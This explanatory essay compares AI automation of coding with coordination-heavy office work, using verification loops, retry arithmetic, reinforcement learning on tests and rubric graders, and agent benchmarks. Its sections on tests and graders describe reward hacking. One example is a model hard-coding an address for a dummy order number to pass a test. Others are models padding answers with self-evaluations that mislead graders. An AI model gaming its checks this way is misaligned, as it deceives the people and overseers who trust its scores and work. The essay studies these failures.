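# Why AI automates coding sooner than coordination-heavy office work, and how far each has gone

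## Writing software and coordinating people: the two kinds of work compared

Software developers now leave much of their coding to agents. An agent is an artificial intelligence (AI) model that works toward a goal over many steps, using tools such as a terminal (a window for typed commands), files, email or a browser. Much of other office work consists of meetings, messages and slides through which people settle who does what and who pays for it, and agents have taken over less of that. Observers disagree about whether the gap will close within a year or two or last much longer, partly because they use "automate" to mean several different things.

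Most firms do both kinds of work, often for the same purpose. Imagine an online furniture shop with a few hundred staff, where customers keep phoning to correct their delivery address after ordering. The head of customer service wants to let customers change the address on the website, which requires a software change, and to keep the phone line open at weekends, which requires a budget proposal.

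### The software change

The shop keeps its website's code in a repository, which stores a software project's files and their full history. A developer or an agent works on a separate copy, not the live version, and then opens a pull request, which is a proposal to change the repository. A computer then runs tests to check whether the work is acceptable. One test might place a dummy order, change its address and confirm that the shipping label shows the new address. The next step is code review, where another developer reads the change and either approves it or sends it back before it joins the product.

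| Step | What it produces | Who must know | Who must consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | A short written description of the feature | The development team | The product manager, who ranks the team's tasks |
| Settling the rule | A cut-off: customers may change the address until the warehouse prints the label | Developer, warehouse, customer service | The warehouse manager |
| Writing the code | Changed files and new tests | Nobody yet | Nobody |
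| Opening the pull request | The proposed change, with the results of the automatic checks | The reviewers | Nobody; the checks pass or fail |
| Code review | Comments and a corrected version | Developers who work on the same files | At least one reviewer |
| Release | A new version of the website | Customer service, warehouse, customers | The person in charge of releases |

In many projects, agents already write the code and open the pull request. Robbes and colleagues, cited in *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026), examined more than 120,000 repositories and estimated that between 22% and 29% had adopted coding agents by February 2026. Li and colleagues, cited in the same paper, describe the new arrangement as "agent-authored, human-reviewed", meaning that a person still approves the agent's changes.

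### The budget proposal

The weekend phone line needs a spreadsheet of costs, a two-page proposal and a few slides, but no code. These documents are deliverables, meaning finished work that one person hands to another. The phone line also needs money from the same budget as the warehouse and the marketing department.

| Step | What it produces | Who must know | Who must consent |
|---|---|---|---|
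| Request | A rough sum and a reason | The director above customer service | That director |
| Gathering figures | A spreadsheet of call volumes, wages and shifts | Personnel and the data analyst, who supply the numbers | Finance, to the assumptions |
| Drafting | The proposal and the slides | Nobody yet | Nobody |
| Soundings | A revised draft, some promises, some objections | Heads of the departments that want the same money | Informally, anyone who could block it |
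| Budget meeting | A decision, perhaps for a smaller sum | All department heads | The finance director and the chief executive |
| Follow-up | A budget line, job advertisements, a new rota | Personnel and the phone staff | The employees who will work weekends |

In each table, only the row for writing the software change or budget proposal has "nobody" in both of the last two columns. After that step, a failed test can stop the software change before any colleague has spent time on it. The budget proposal has no equivalent test. Even if all its sums are correct, the head of marketing may oppose it because marketing wants the money.

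### What coordination is

Most of the remaining rows describe coordination work, which means managing how people's tasks depend on one another by sharing context, settling who does what and getting agreement. *The Interdisciplinary Study of Coordination*, a 1994 survey by Malone and Crowston that drew on computer science, economics and organization theory, defines coordination as "managing dependencies between activities". By this definition, activities that do not depend on each other need no coordination.

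Malone and Crowston listed common types of dependency and the usual ways of handling them, and most of these types occur in the shop. Customer service and marketing compete for the same limited sum of money. Firms handle shared resources like this with budgets, priority orders or a manager's decision. The developer cannot finish until the warehouse sets the cut-off, and a prerequisite of this kind calls for notification and tracking. The department heads must all be free at the same hour, which calls for scheduling. The two projects also depend on each other, because customers who correct their own addresses phone less, and the finance director may well ask how much of the weekend line the shop still needs.

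Malone and Crowston deliberately used the word "coordination" broadly, to include the "political processes" that manage conflicting interests among people whose activities depend on each other. They also noted that a programmer usually controls the incentives of a program module completely, while people's motives are often very complex, and understanding them is usually an important part of coordinating people. On this view, persuading the head of marketing is part of the work of passing a budget.

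Developers also coordinate, and managers also make things. Kevin Crowston mapped how a large computer manufacturer changed its software, using 16 interviews with 12 people. According to AcaWiki's *A coordination theory approach to organizational process design*, the resulting two-page flow chart contained many dependencies. The head of customer service, meanwhile, has to build a spreadsheet, which is much closer to programming than to persuasion. Microsoft's 2025 analysis of work patterns among users of its office software includes a task that falls between the two kinds of work. A price change is simple in itself, but it can take days and several meetings because marketing has the content, analytics has the data and finance has the budget.

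### How much of the week each takes

The most detailed figures on how developers spend their time come from Kumar, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Time Warp*. In June and July 2024 they asked 484 Microsoft developers in India and the United States how many hours they had spent on each of 16 activities over the last five workdays. Communication and meetings took the most time, about 12% of the week. Coding took about 11%, debugging (finding and fixing faults) 9%, designing new systems 6% and code review 5%. The figures rely on memory and cover only one company, which was in the middle of a security push at the time. Only 8% of the invited developers completed the survey.

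Other surveys report higher shares, partly because they define "coding" differently. *Knowledge Activation* (2026) cites two surveys that found a share of 16%, one by the research firm IDC in 2024 and one by the software company Atlassian in 2025, which had 3,500 respondents in six countries. It also cites a study that found more than 60% by counting debugging and refactoring (tidying code without changing what it does) as coding.

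AI tools have since changed how developers divide their time. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026) surveyed developers twice, and in the first round 81% reported spending less time writing code when they used an assistant. On a five-point scale where 3 means about the same time as before, reviewing code was the only one of six activities to score above 3, at 3.15 in the second round. The Microsoft hours, from mid-2024, therefore probably overstate the time that a developer with a capable agent now spends writing code.

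The largest recent data set on managers comes from Hubstaff, a vendor of time-tracking software. It covers more than 140,000 workers in 17,000 organizations, according to HRTech Cube's *New Study Finds Employees Average Only 2–3 Hours of Focus Time*. Mukherjee's *How Many Meetings Are Too Many?*, written for Hubstaff, reports that managers spend about nine hours a week in meetings in 2026, or roughly 25% of their time, while staff who manage nobody spend about four hours, or 10%. Tracked time doesn't rely on workers' memories, but firms that install a tracker may not be typical. The figures are also hard to reconcile, because the same article says the average workday includes about 185 minutes of meetings, which would come to more than 15 hours a week.

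The finding that managers meet more than the people they manage is more reliable than any exact figure. Rebecca Hinds, who has studied meetings for 15 years, found the same pattern in unproductive meetings alone. Her figures in Fortune (2026) show that managers lost 5.8 hours a week to such meetings in 2024, while individual contributors lost 3.7.

Estimates for other groups vary widely. A Norwegian study, whose abstract appears in The Living Library, found that meetings take 12% of all work hours but 14% of firms' wage bills, which suggests that better-paid staff attend more of them. In *AutoMeet* (2025), 41 people in automotive engineering reported spending 51.2% of their working time in meetings. In a survey for *APEX-Agents* (2026), 227 bankers, consultants and lawyers reported spending 14.3% of their time in meetings, 13.5% on other communication and 47.4% on the core activities of their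 profession. For investment banking analysts, those core activities are mainly financial modelling, research and data analysis, but they also include preparing and giving presentations (11.9% of core time) and managing stakeholders (6%).

### Three claims that are easy to confuse

The claim that AI will automate a kind of work can mean that an agent can do a task, that it can finish the task without a person handling the coordination, or that a job disappears. An agent that writes the address feature and passes the tests has done a task. To finish it without a person handling the coordination, the agent would also have to find out when the warehouse prints its labels, get the warehouse manager to accept the cut-off, answer the reviewer's objections and tell customer service what has changed. Even then, the shop might keep its developer because forty other features are waiting, or it might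 dismiss the developer while agents still did only half the work because sales had fallen.

In *Will AI replace coders*, Vredenburgh and Wong (2026) object to two common inferences: from what a model can do to its effect on work, and from coding jobs to jobs in general. They point out that tests comparing an agent's deliverable with a professional's cover a single task attempted once. Such a test can support the claim that an agent can do the task, but it provides little evidence about the effect on work or about jobs in general, and claims about each of those need their own evidence.

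*Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2026) makes a related division, describing much knowledge work as a "decide-execute-deliver sandwich" in which AI compresses execution, while deciding and delivering resist automation in a way that better models alone will not overcome. The furniture shop gives some reason to split the outer layers further. An agent with access to the right file or person could look up when the warehouse prints labels. The finance director's approval, however, requires authority, which a model does not gain by becoming more capable. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is therefore stronger for approvals of this kind than for facts the agent lacks.

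Exposure is the degree to which AI could do, or greatly speed up, an occupation's tasks. Researchers typically score it task by task. Exposure does not by itself mean job loss. For example, Wladawsky-Berger (2026) notes that several widely discussed studies rank programming among the most exposed occupations, then asks why software engineering jobs have not begun to disappear.

### The forecasts of February 2026

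That month, two people in the AI industry made forecasts that reached a wide audience, and both reasoned from programming to the rest of office work. Matt Shumer, who runs the AI company OthersideAI, published an essay on February 9. By Vredenburgh and Wong's account, it presented software engineers as "the first domino", with all other knowledge work to follow. In the abridged version, *Something big is happening in AI* (2026), Shumer describes asking an agent for an app, leaving the computer for four hours and returning to a finished product that the agent had opened, clicked through and corrected by itself. Shumer argues that law, finance, medicine, accounting and consulting come next, and cites AI developers who expect this within one to five years.

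The example is good evidence that an agent can do a long task, but weaker evidence about coordination, because Shumer requested, tested and accepted the app without a warehouse manager's input. Shumer concedes that long-standing trust, regulation and the need for someone to sign off and take legal responsibility will slow things down, though he does not consider any of them permanent protection. Narayanan and Kapoor draw nearly the opposite lesson from software. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), they argue that software has very few regulatory barriers, so if AI has not caused mass layoffs there, most other professions are likely to be even better protected.

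Mustafa Suleyman, the chief executive of Microsoft AI, predicted a shorter timeline in an interview with the Financial Times. He expected "human-level performance on most, if not all, professional tasks", according to The Decoder's *Microsoft AI CEO*. He also predicted that AI would fully automate most of the computer tasks of lawyers, accountants, project managers and marketing people within 12 to 18 months. Of these jobs, project management is especially relevant here because it is largely coordination. As evidence, Suleyman said that software engineers already used AI for the vast majority of their code production. The headline of Angelo (2026), *Microsoft AI chief gives it 18 months*, broadened "most tasks" to "all white-collar work".

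ARY News' *Microsoft AI chief predicts end of white-collar work in 18 months* (2026) dates the interview to February 11, 2026, so Suleyman's window of 12 to 18 months runs from February 11 to August 11, 2027. Sarah O'Connor, in The Straits Times' *A meeting a day keeps the robots away* (2026), has already called the prediction "profoundly incorrect yet also quite useful", arguing that such forecasts underrate what other people's jobs entail.

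Suleyman had softened the message by then. *Microsoft AI CEO says AI will take over mundane tasks* (Okemwa, 2026) reported that he said in June that AI would automate mundane tasks but would not take over white-collar jobs in the next 18 months. *AI Leaders Move Away From Job Loss Narrative* (Mousicos, 2026) also treated this as a retreat. But the June statement was about jobs, while the February forecast was about tasks, so both could turn out to be true.

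## Why code can be checked, retried and learned from automatically

The forecasts of February 2026 reasoned from programming to other office work, so their strength depends on why AI automated programming first. Part of the reason appears in Shumer's example, where the agent could correct its own app because running it showed whether it worked and a failed attempt had almost no consequences. An agent writing a proposal to persuade a finance director can't test it by running it, and a failed attempt has greater consequences.

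### An agent fixes a bug

Suppose the furniture shop has released its address feature, and customers who pay by invoice complain that their sofas still go to the old address. A developer passes the complaint to an agent that has its own copy of the repository. The agent might then work as follows:

1. It writes a test that reproduces the complaint. The test places a dummy invoice order, changes the address from 4 Station Road to 12 Mill Lane and prints a label.
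2. It runs the test, which fails. The error message gives the expected address, the address on the label and the line of code that compared them.
3. It searches the code and finds that invoice orders keep a second copy of the address. It edits the program so that every label uses the address in the customer's account.
4. It runs all the shop's tests. The new test passes, but an older one now fails, because labels for gifts show the buyer's address and not the recipient's.
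5. It undoes the edit with one command, since the repository keeps the earlier version. This time it leaves the labels alone and updates the second copy whenever a customer changes the address.
6. It runs the tests again, they all pass, and it opens a pull request.

On a small project this can take a few minutes. The agent didn't ask anyone any questions, and each failure gave it a specific clue about what to try next. The bad edit did no harm because no real gift went to the wrong house.

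Microsoft, which sells coding agents, credits this loop with changing how developers work. It says AI tools first suggested single lines of code, then drafted whole features for a person to edit, then took on entire tasks, and that one person can now run several agents on a shared list of tasks. According to Microsoft, the last two stages became possible because agents could check their own work "without a human in the loop". The company argues that legal, finance and marketing departments must each build an equivalent loop.

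### The finance director cannot be reset

An agent can draft the proposal for the weekend phone line, and a computer can check that the costs add up, but the rest of the feedback has to come from people. The finance director may read the proposal on Thursday and discuss it at a budget meeting two weeks later. If the answer is "not this year", the head of customer service still doesn't know whether the cost was too high, the call figures looked doubtful or marketing had already secured the money.

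An office proposal is also harder to retry than code because the first attempt changes the conditions for the second. By then, a director has seen the earlier version, other departments have prepared their objections and part of the budget has been spent. An agent can restore the code and rerun a test fifty times in an afternoon, but it can't reset the director's opinion, and a director who receives a fifth version of the same proposal may stop reading.

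People have partial substitutes for a test. The head of customer service can show the draft to a friendly colleague first, and an agent could rehearse with a second model that plays the finance director. Either the colleague or the model will sometimes approve a proposal the real director would reject, and the effect of these errors can be calculated.

### What a check is worth

If an agent solves a certain kind of task in 40% of its attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance that five attempts all fail is 0.6^5, or about 8%. At least one attempt therefore succeeds about 92% of the time. With a perfect check to identify the successful attempt, the agent can complete about 92% of these tasks instead of 40%, without any improvement in the model.

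Now suppose the check accepts every correct answer but also accepts a share *f* of the wrong ones. If *p* is the chance that an attempt is correct, the chance that an accepted answer is correct is

p / (p + (1 − p) × f).

With p = 0.4 and f = 0.2, 100 attempts contain 40 correct answers and 60 wrong ones. The check accepts all 40 correct answers and 12 of the wrong ones, so 40 of the 52 accepted answers, or 77%, are correct. Without a check, every answer is accepted (f = 1) and 40% are correct.

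The table gives other values. Its third column assumes that the agent stops at the first accepted answer and gives up after five attempts.

| Share of wrong answers accepted (f) | Accepted answer is correct (p = 0.4) | Task ends with a correct answer within five attempts (p = 0.4) | Accepted answer is correct (p = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (perfect check) | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| 0.05 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.69 |
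| 0.2 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.36 |
| 0.5 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.18 |
| 1 (no check) | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.10 |

With an imperfect check, extra attempts soon stop helping. If the check accepts a fifth of wrong answers (f = 0.2), the agent's final answer will still be wrong in 23% of cases, even if it is allowed a thousand attempts. Hard tasks need a stricter check than easy ones, because when only one attempt in ten is correct, most of the answers that pass this check are wrong.

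Real attempts are rarely independent. If the agent misunderstands the warehouse's cut-off rule in one attempt, it will probably misunderstand it in all five. In the extreme case, a model always solves the same 40% of tasks and never solves the rest, so five attempts solve no more tasks than one. Assuming independence can also underestimate the benefit of retrying. The agent that fixed the invoice bug learned from its failed edit, so its second attempt had a better chance than its first.

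### Training on the same check

Companies that build models can use the same check during training, through reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned a high score. A score that comes from an automatic check rather than a person's opinion is called a verifiable reward. For each coding task, the model generates a batch of attempts, a program runs the tests on each one, and the training software adjusts the model to favor attempts like the successful ones.

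One widely used version is group relative policy optimization, which scores each attempt against the others in its batch. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) lists the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 among the systems that used it. Suppose two of five attempts pass the tests and earn 1 each, while the other three earn 0. The average is 0.4 and the standard deviation is about 0.49. Subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation gives each success a score of +1.22 and each failure a score of −0.82. If all five attempts fail, they all get the same score and the model learns nothing from the batch, so the hard part of such training is often finding any successful attempt to reinforce.

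*What Broke & Why* (2026), a book of practical lessons about this stage of training, says engineers prefer such rewards where they can get them because a program returns the same score every time. It also runs almost instantly, costs almost nothing, and can't be swayed by flattery. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists mathematics, code, formal logic, factual questions with an answer in a database, and games as the areas where a computer can supply the score. The list doesn't include budget proposals. A firm could record its past proposals and the decisions on them, but it might have only a few dozen a year, each from a different situation, while a test can grade thousands of attempts at the same task.

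Code also suits language models because they learn first by predicting text, and code, error messages and test results are all text. Public repositories also hold a huge number of worked examples, often including the bug report, the discussion, the fix and a test for detecting the bug if it returns. Presentations and contracts are plentiful too, but the files seldom record who objected to an earlier draft or why they gave in.

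*Cognitive Dark Matter* (Mineault, Griffiths and Escola, 2026) makes this point more broadly. It proposes that AI's abilities are uneven because some mental functions shape what people do but are hard to infer from behavior alone, so models lack a training signal for them. The paper includes social reasoning, emotional intelligence and metacognition (awareness of one's own thinking) among these functions. This is a hypothesis, supported mainly by evidence that current tests and brain data concentrate on abilities AI has already mastered. But it fits the budget meeting well, since the minutes record the decision and leave out most of the reasons.

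### What tests leave out

Code can pass its tests and still not be good software. The agent might fix the invoice bug by copying the same few lines into eleven places. Every test would pass, but the next developer to change the address rules would have to find all eleven copies. Tests also can't establish that customers wanted the feature, or that the warehouse chose a sensible cut-off. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* concludes that verifiable rewards usually capture "only a narrow notion of quality", and recommends them as a complement to human judgment.

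Training can make this worse. In the retry formula *f* is fixed, but training reinforces every answer that passes, including wrong ones, so wrong answers that the test accepts become more common. Suppose the test always uses dummy order number 999. A model could pass by adding a rule that prints 12 Mill Lane whenever the order number is 999. This is called reward hacking, where the score rises but the quality it should measure doesn't. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* treats solutions that exploit weak tests as the only way training on verifiable rewards goes wrong, but this category is broad. *What Broke & Why* calls automatic checks hard to game only "when the proxy equals the goal".

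Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, writes that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems and is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, but has great difficulty working out what the user wanted. Training on automatic scores may be the cause, but this is one commentator's reading of early reactions and doesn't establish that.

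### Rubrics and model graders

Some office work done in software already has automatic checks. *UI-Mate* (2026) trains agents to operate ordinary programs through the screen, and each training task includes a small program that inspects the state of the computer afterwards. That program must return 0 for the starting state and 1 for a finished example. "Move the budget meeting to Thursday at ten" can have such a check because the calendar either shows the new time or doesn't. Writing these tasks by hand takes a lot of work, since the instruction, the starting state and the check must all agree, so *UI-Mate* generates them automatically and then tests whether each check matches its instruction. This method doesn't work for a task like getting marketing to accept a smaller budget, because a computer can't restore the starting state.

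Documents have no automatic check, so developers grade them with a rubric, which is a list of criteria. A second model, the grader, checks whether the document meets each criterion. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), each criterion has a weight, and the reward is the weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight. A rubric for the phone-line proposal might give 3 points for stating the full yearly cost, 2 for citing the call figures, 2 for considering a cheaper option and 1 for staying within two pages. A draft that omits only the cheaper option would score 6 out of 8, or 0.75. This score is more informative than a pass or a fail, and a computer can produce thousands of scores overnight.

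Someone still has to decide what belongs in the rubric. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) describes this problem in financial services, where agents search large document collections. Whether an agent has rephrased a search well depends on regulation and on the terms each institution uses, so only a specialist can judge it, and specialists don't have time to grade as many attempts as training requires. The paper proposes collecting a small, fixed amount of expert judgment, turning it into criteria, and combining these with automatic measures of whether the search found the right documents.

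The grader can also be wrong in ways that a model learns to exploit. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) represents a grader's score as a sum:

score = true quality + bias + random noise.

The bias may favor long answers, flattering ones, or ones that assert their own correctness. Reward hacking occurs when training raises the bias term instead of true quality. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites earlier work in which models in training began adding long evaluations of their own answers, which misled the graders. In office work, the equivalent would be a proposal that ends with a paragraph on how thoroughly the writer considered the alternatives.

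*Rubric Dropout* measures the problem by having two graders score the same answers. Every 20 training steps, the current model's answers to unfamiliar tasks are scored by the grader used in training and by a stronger model from a different family. If the training grader's scores keep rising relative to the stronger model's, the model is learning what its grader rewards. The stronger model can also be wrong, but a constant bias in either grader can't make the gap widen.

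*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) gives the most encouraging evidence for model graders. It reports training small open models, of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, on medical, financial and legal tasks with rewards from different graders. A more trusted grader then scored the models on separate tasks. The paper concludes that this kind of training is robust to erroneous rewards.

The two sets of results can be reconciled, because some grading errors affect training more than others. Group relative policy optimization subtracts the batch average from each score, so a grader that gives every answer an extra 0.1 has no effect on what the model learns. Random errors largely cancel over many attempts, but a preference for long answers doesn't, because the longer answers in each batch score above the average and the model learns to write more. A cheap grader may therefore be good enough if its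 mistakes are scattered rather than all favoring something the model can easily supply.

Skill gained from automatic checks doesn't readily carry over to open-ended work. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) compared training on verifiable tasks with training on chat, and automatic checks with a reward model, which is trained on human preferences to score answers. Training on chat with a reward model improved mathematics and code nearly as much as training on mathematics with an automatic check. But open-ended answers improved only with a reward model, and gains from an automatic check leveled off whatever the model practiced on. The experiments covered single replies, not long tasks with tools, so they don't show how such training would affect an agent's work over several days.

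In all of this research, a grader judges the quality of an answer. The results make it plausible that training can improve a draft budget proposal, but none of the studies tests whether the people who control the money approve it.

### Can models judge a proposal?

A model that grades proposals would need to recognize the better of two, much as a finance director does at a budget meeting. The most direct test of this ability comes from research, where people also compete for limited funds with written plans. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can tell which proposals for AI safety research experienced researchers prefer. It used the researchers' own preferences as the answer key because no fact settles which proposal is better.

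Those preferences were hard to establish. Baig and colleagues recruited ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience to score 135 model-written proposals on a scale from 1 to 5. Four people scored each proposal alone, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. Before the discussion, one researcher's preference matched those of the others 53% of the time, barely above chance. Afterward, agreement rose to 68% when counting only judgments in which a researcher felt strongly confident. Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs whose scores differed by at least two points. They estimate that a human expert would choose the preferred proposal 77% of the time on the 92 remaining pairs.

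The models they tested in August 2026 scored between about 41% and 60%, where guessing would give 50%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 did best. Two other leading models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, scored near chance although they were among the best at general agent tasks. Two weaknesses explain some of the errors:

- Swapping the order of the two proposals changed a model's stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points.
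- Models gave too much weight to how closely a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, although the instructions told them not to. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy on the 18 affected pairs rose by 17 points.

There are reasons to expect improvement. Fable 5 rose from 48% to 60% when it reasoned for longer, and it reached 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten points either way. A commenter on the copy of *TASTE* on the LessWrong forum objected that neither side had the resources to form a considered opinion. The timetable supports this for the humans, who had 90 minutes to score every 15 proposals and 60 minutes to discuss them, or ten minutes per proposal.

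The low initial agreement may matter more for office work than the models' scores. If two specialists who read the same plan agree about half the time, one specialist's verdict is a poor training signal, however good the model. Baig and colleagues got a usable answer key by paying for discussion and discarding most of the pairs. A firm that wanted to train an agent on its managers' opinions of proposals would face the same expense. Its managers might also disagree because their interests differ, and discussion may not resolve that.

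A judge that accepts every correct answer can still add almost nothing to retrying if it also accepts most of the wrong ones. *SoundnessBench* (2026) tested whether models could separate sound research proposals from unsound ones. Llama 3.3 70B, an older open model, accepted every proposal that experts considered sound, but it recognized only 5.4% of the unsound ones, so its *f* was about 0.95. At *p* = 0.4, an answer that such a judge accepts is correct 41% of the time, compared with 40% with no judge. With a harsher prompt, the model caught 55.6% of the unsound proposals but rejected a quarter of the sound ones. The accepted answers would then be correct 53% of the time. Newer models may well do better.

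*IdeaTaste* (2026) suggests why polish can mislead a grader. Six models wrote more than 90,000 research proposals from literature that ended in 2025, and the study compared them with papers published in the same fields in 2026. Experts who didn't know which proposals came from AI rated the AI proposals below the human papers, and the gap was smallest in presentation and largest in expected success. A rubric that rewards clear structure and complete sections would measure presentation, where the models were already closest to people.

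Results differ when the goal is a number. In the same month as *TASTE*, Anthropic reported on agents that looked for ways to reduce ten alignment failures, such as deception, in other models. Each failure had a measurable score. In the deception experiment, the agents' best method beat ideas from experienced researchers, and it still worked on a model 4.5 times larger. Both studies concern AI safety research, but only in the second could the agents try an idea and see how it changed the score.

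### A growing gap?

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) generalize this contrast in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They write that most evaluations of whether AI can automate AI research use tasks where success is easy to verify, and that progress on these tasks has been rapid. They believe a "growing chasm" separates this progress from performance on open-ended tasks, where somebody must choose the question, decide what would count as an answer and notice when an approach has failed. If they are right, a steep rise in coding scores is weak evidence of how soon agents will handle work like the budget proposal.

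*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment based on the central questions of two unpublished papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use, additional computing power and open web access. The agents completed all the engineering without human help. The original authors then reviewed the agents' papers as they would conference submissions and rejected both, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

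The agents' logs suggest that a missing check was not the whole problem. As instructed, the agents had sent their drafts to AI reviewers, which never recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds. The AI reviews also raised many of the faults that the human authors later found, so the check was fairly accurate. The agents responded by adding caveats to weak findings, and neither fundamentally changed its approach after the first ten hours. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. In terms of the retry formula, *p* was close to zero, and even a perfect check can't find a success when every attempt fails.

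Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew they were reading an agent's work and may have preferred their own methods. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the two projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software, and saw nearly all the same failures. The accompanying essay, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, calls the findings tentative and acknowledges that its writers are known for doubting forecasts of explosive AI progress. It leaves open how quickly targeted training could overcome the agents' weaknesses.

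The results show a gap in mid-2026, but showing that it is growing would require repeating the experiment with newer models, which Kapoor and colleagues plan to do. Other evidence suggests that the gap may be narrowing in places. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) found that the newest models design better studies than those a leading political scientist has published, but mostly fail to pick better questions. *TasteVal* (2026) compares AI systems with human experts on "experimental research taste". Hall and Myers cite analyses concluding that this ability has doubled every three months since December 2025 and now exceeds an expert baseline. Rapid progress would be least surprising in this part of research judgment, because the result of one experiment can guide the next, much as a failed test guides the next edit to code.

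## Why agents find what they need more easily in code than in conversations

Before an agent can check its work, it has to find the facts the work depends on. The agent that fixed the invoice bug found them by searching the code. An agent drafting the proposal for the weekend phone line needs to know how many customers call on Saturdays, what overtime costs and whether marketing still wants the same money. Somebody at the furniture shop knows each of these facts, but the agent may not know whom to ask or where to look.

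### What a repository holds

Suppose an agent needs to find out when customers can no longer change an address. The code running on the website contains the current rule. The repository's history shows that a developer moved the cut-off from packing to label printing in May, and the pull request includes the warehouse manager's reason. If this leaves any doubt, the agent can test the rule with a dummy order.

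The budget proposal also has a current state, but no single file contains it. A January spreadsheet lists 300 Saturday calls. In March the data analyst corrected the figure to 220 in a chat message, and in April the finance director said on a call that only calls longer than two minutes should count. The spreadsheet still lists 300, and nothing marks it as out of date. The agent also can't run a command to learn which figure the director will accept.

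*Work Agents* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "work openness" for how much of a task's information and rules an agent must discover for itself. The invoice bug was open in this sense too, because nobody had told the agent that invoice orders keep a second copy of the address. But the agent could find the copy with a search and run a test to confirm that it mattered.

Repositories don't contain everything a developer needs either. Render's *Four minutes after midnight Codex said the page was live* points out that most software teams keep some of their knowledge in task tickets and chat. Lopopolo's *Harness engineering* (2026) describes how an OpenAI team dealt with this while building a product of about a million lines, all written by the company's Codex agents. Knowledge in chat threads, shared documents or people's heads "effectively doesn't exist" for the agent, so the team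 moved it into the repository, including plans and decision logs.

The team first put all its instructions in one large file, which soon filled with outdated rules that agents couldn't tell from valid ones. The team replaced it with a guide of about 100 lines that points to more detailed documents. Automatic checks now look for broken links and outdated pages, and an agent regularly compares the documents with what the code does. An agent couldn't check a budget committee's minutes this way, however tidy they were, because there is no running program to compare them with. Lopopolo warns that the results depend on heavy investment in this particular repository, which the team started from nothing.

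### A test with 3,000 messages

In *SlackBench*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2026) tested how well agents find information in projects spread across code and conversation. They set up real research projects with people as project leads and coding agents as their research assistants, all communicating through Slack, a workplace chat program. The projects produced 15 channels with about 3,000 messages, linked to 14 repositories and 9 shared documents. People wrote about 35% of the messages and substantially rewrote another 35%.

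Li and colleagues then put 140 questions to 33 combinations of a model and the software that runs it as an agent. The agents could search and read the messages and repositories but not change them, and had 20 minutes per question. The best combination was Gemini 4 Argon running in Antigravity, both made by Google. Three researchers who had not helped build the test answered the same questions and could also use AI tools.

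| Kind of question | Number | Example | Gemini 4 Argon | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a fact | 58 | What does Ryan still have to do on this project? | 71% | 91% |
| Recognizing a question that has no valid answer | 48 | How much did a new prompt format lower a model's score? | 90% | 90% |
| Summarizing | 14 | What has Marcus contributed, for a recommendation letter? | 77% | 82% |
| Inferring how people behave | 20 | Who keeps taking credit for someone else's work? | 83% | 75% |
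| Average of the four kinds | 140 | | 80% | 84.5% |

Of the 33 combinations, 28 scored below 66%, but the best one was close to the human average, which is uncertain (the 95% interval runs from 77% to 92%). It trailed people most on questions that required finding facts. The strongest agent on those questions, which ran Meta's Muse Wonder, reached 81%, ten points below people.

### Mistaken questions and outdated messages

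Some questions contained a false premise. One was which of three experimental conditions Jordan had recommended removing. Nancy had recommended removing the "collaborative" condition, and Jordan had then agreed. The agent found both messages and noted the contradiction, but treated Jordan's agreement as close enough. It answered that Jordan had recommended the change, which was scored as wrong.

The agent named the right condition, but in coordination work it often matters who proposed something and who only went along with it. If an agent reports that the finance director proposed a smaller phone line, the head of customer service may take that as a promise of money.

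OpenAI's models had particular trouble with questions that had no valid answer. They tended to give a specific answer first and mention only at the end that it rested on a different premise. GPT-6 Astra did this on 25% of these questions, compared with 8% for Claude Opus 5.5.

Other failures came from trusting early messages. One question asked whether a researcher had used the old or the new version of a testing program. An agent found a message saying that the new version lacked a necessary option and concluded that the researcher had used the old one, even though it had also retrieved later messages in which the team added the option to the new version and ran the experiments there. Agents also mistook plans for results. When asked about a section of a paper that the team had proposed but never written, an agent might describe its contents anyway.

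*MMEnterprise-Bench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined outdated information more systematically, using 30 simulated projects with 7,140 messages, emails, notes, slides and other records. When someone corrected a figure or moved a deadline, the old record stayed in place. In one project, a deadline moved from 8 p.m. on September 1 to 6 p.m. on September 2. GPT-5.6 Sol gave the current deadline correctly but gave the same answer when asked for the deadline before the change.

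When given ten records per question, GPT-5.6 Sol answered 83% of the questions that depended on a single written record. It answered about a third of those about conflicting or revised records, and just over half when given fifty. Search explains part of this failure, because a separate program chose the records and the first ten contained only 41% of the necessary evidence. A model that could search again, as the agents in *SlackBench* could, might do better.

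### Messages as plain files

The agents in *SlackBench* normally searched the messages through special tools. Li and colleagues tried giving them the whole message history as plain files, which they could open and search with the same terminal commands they use on code. This raised the average score by 7.85 percentage points across seven combinations of model and software.

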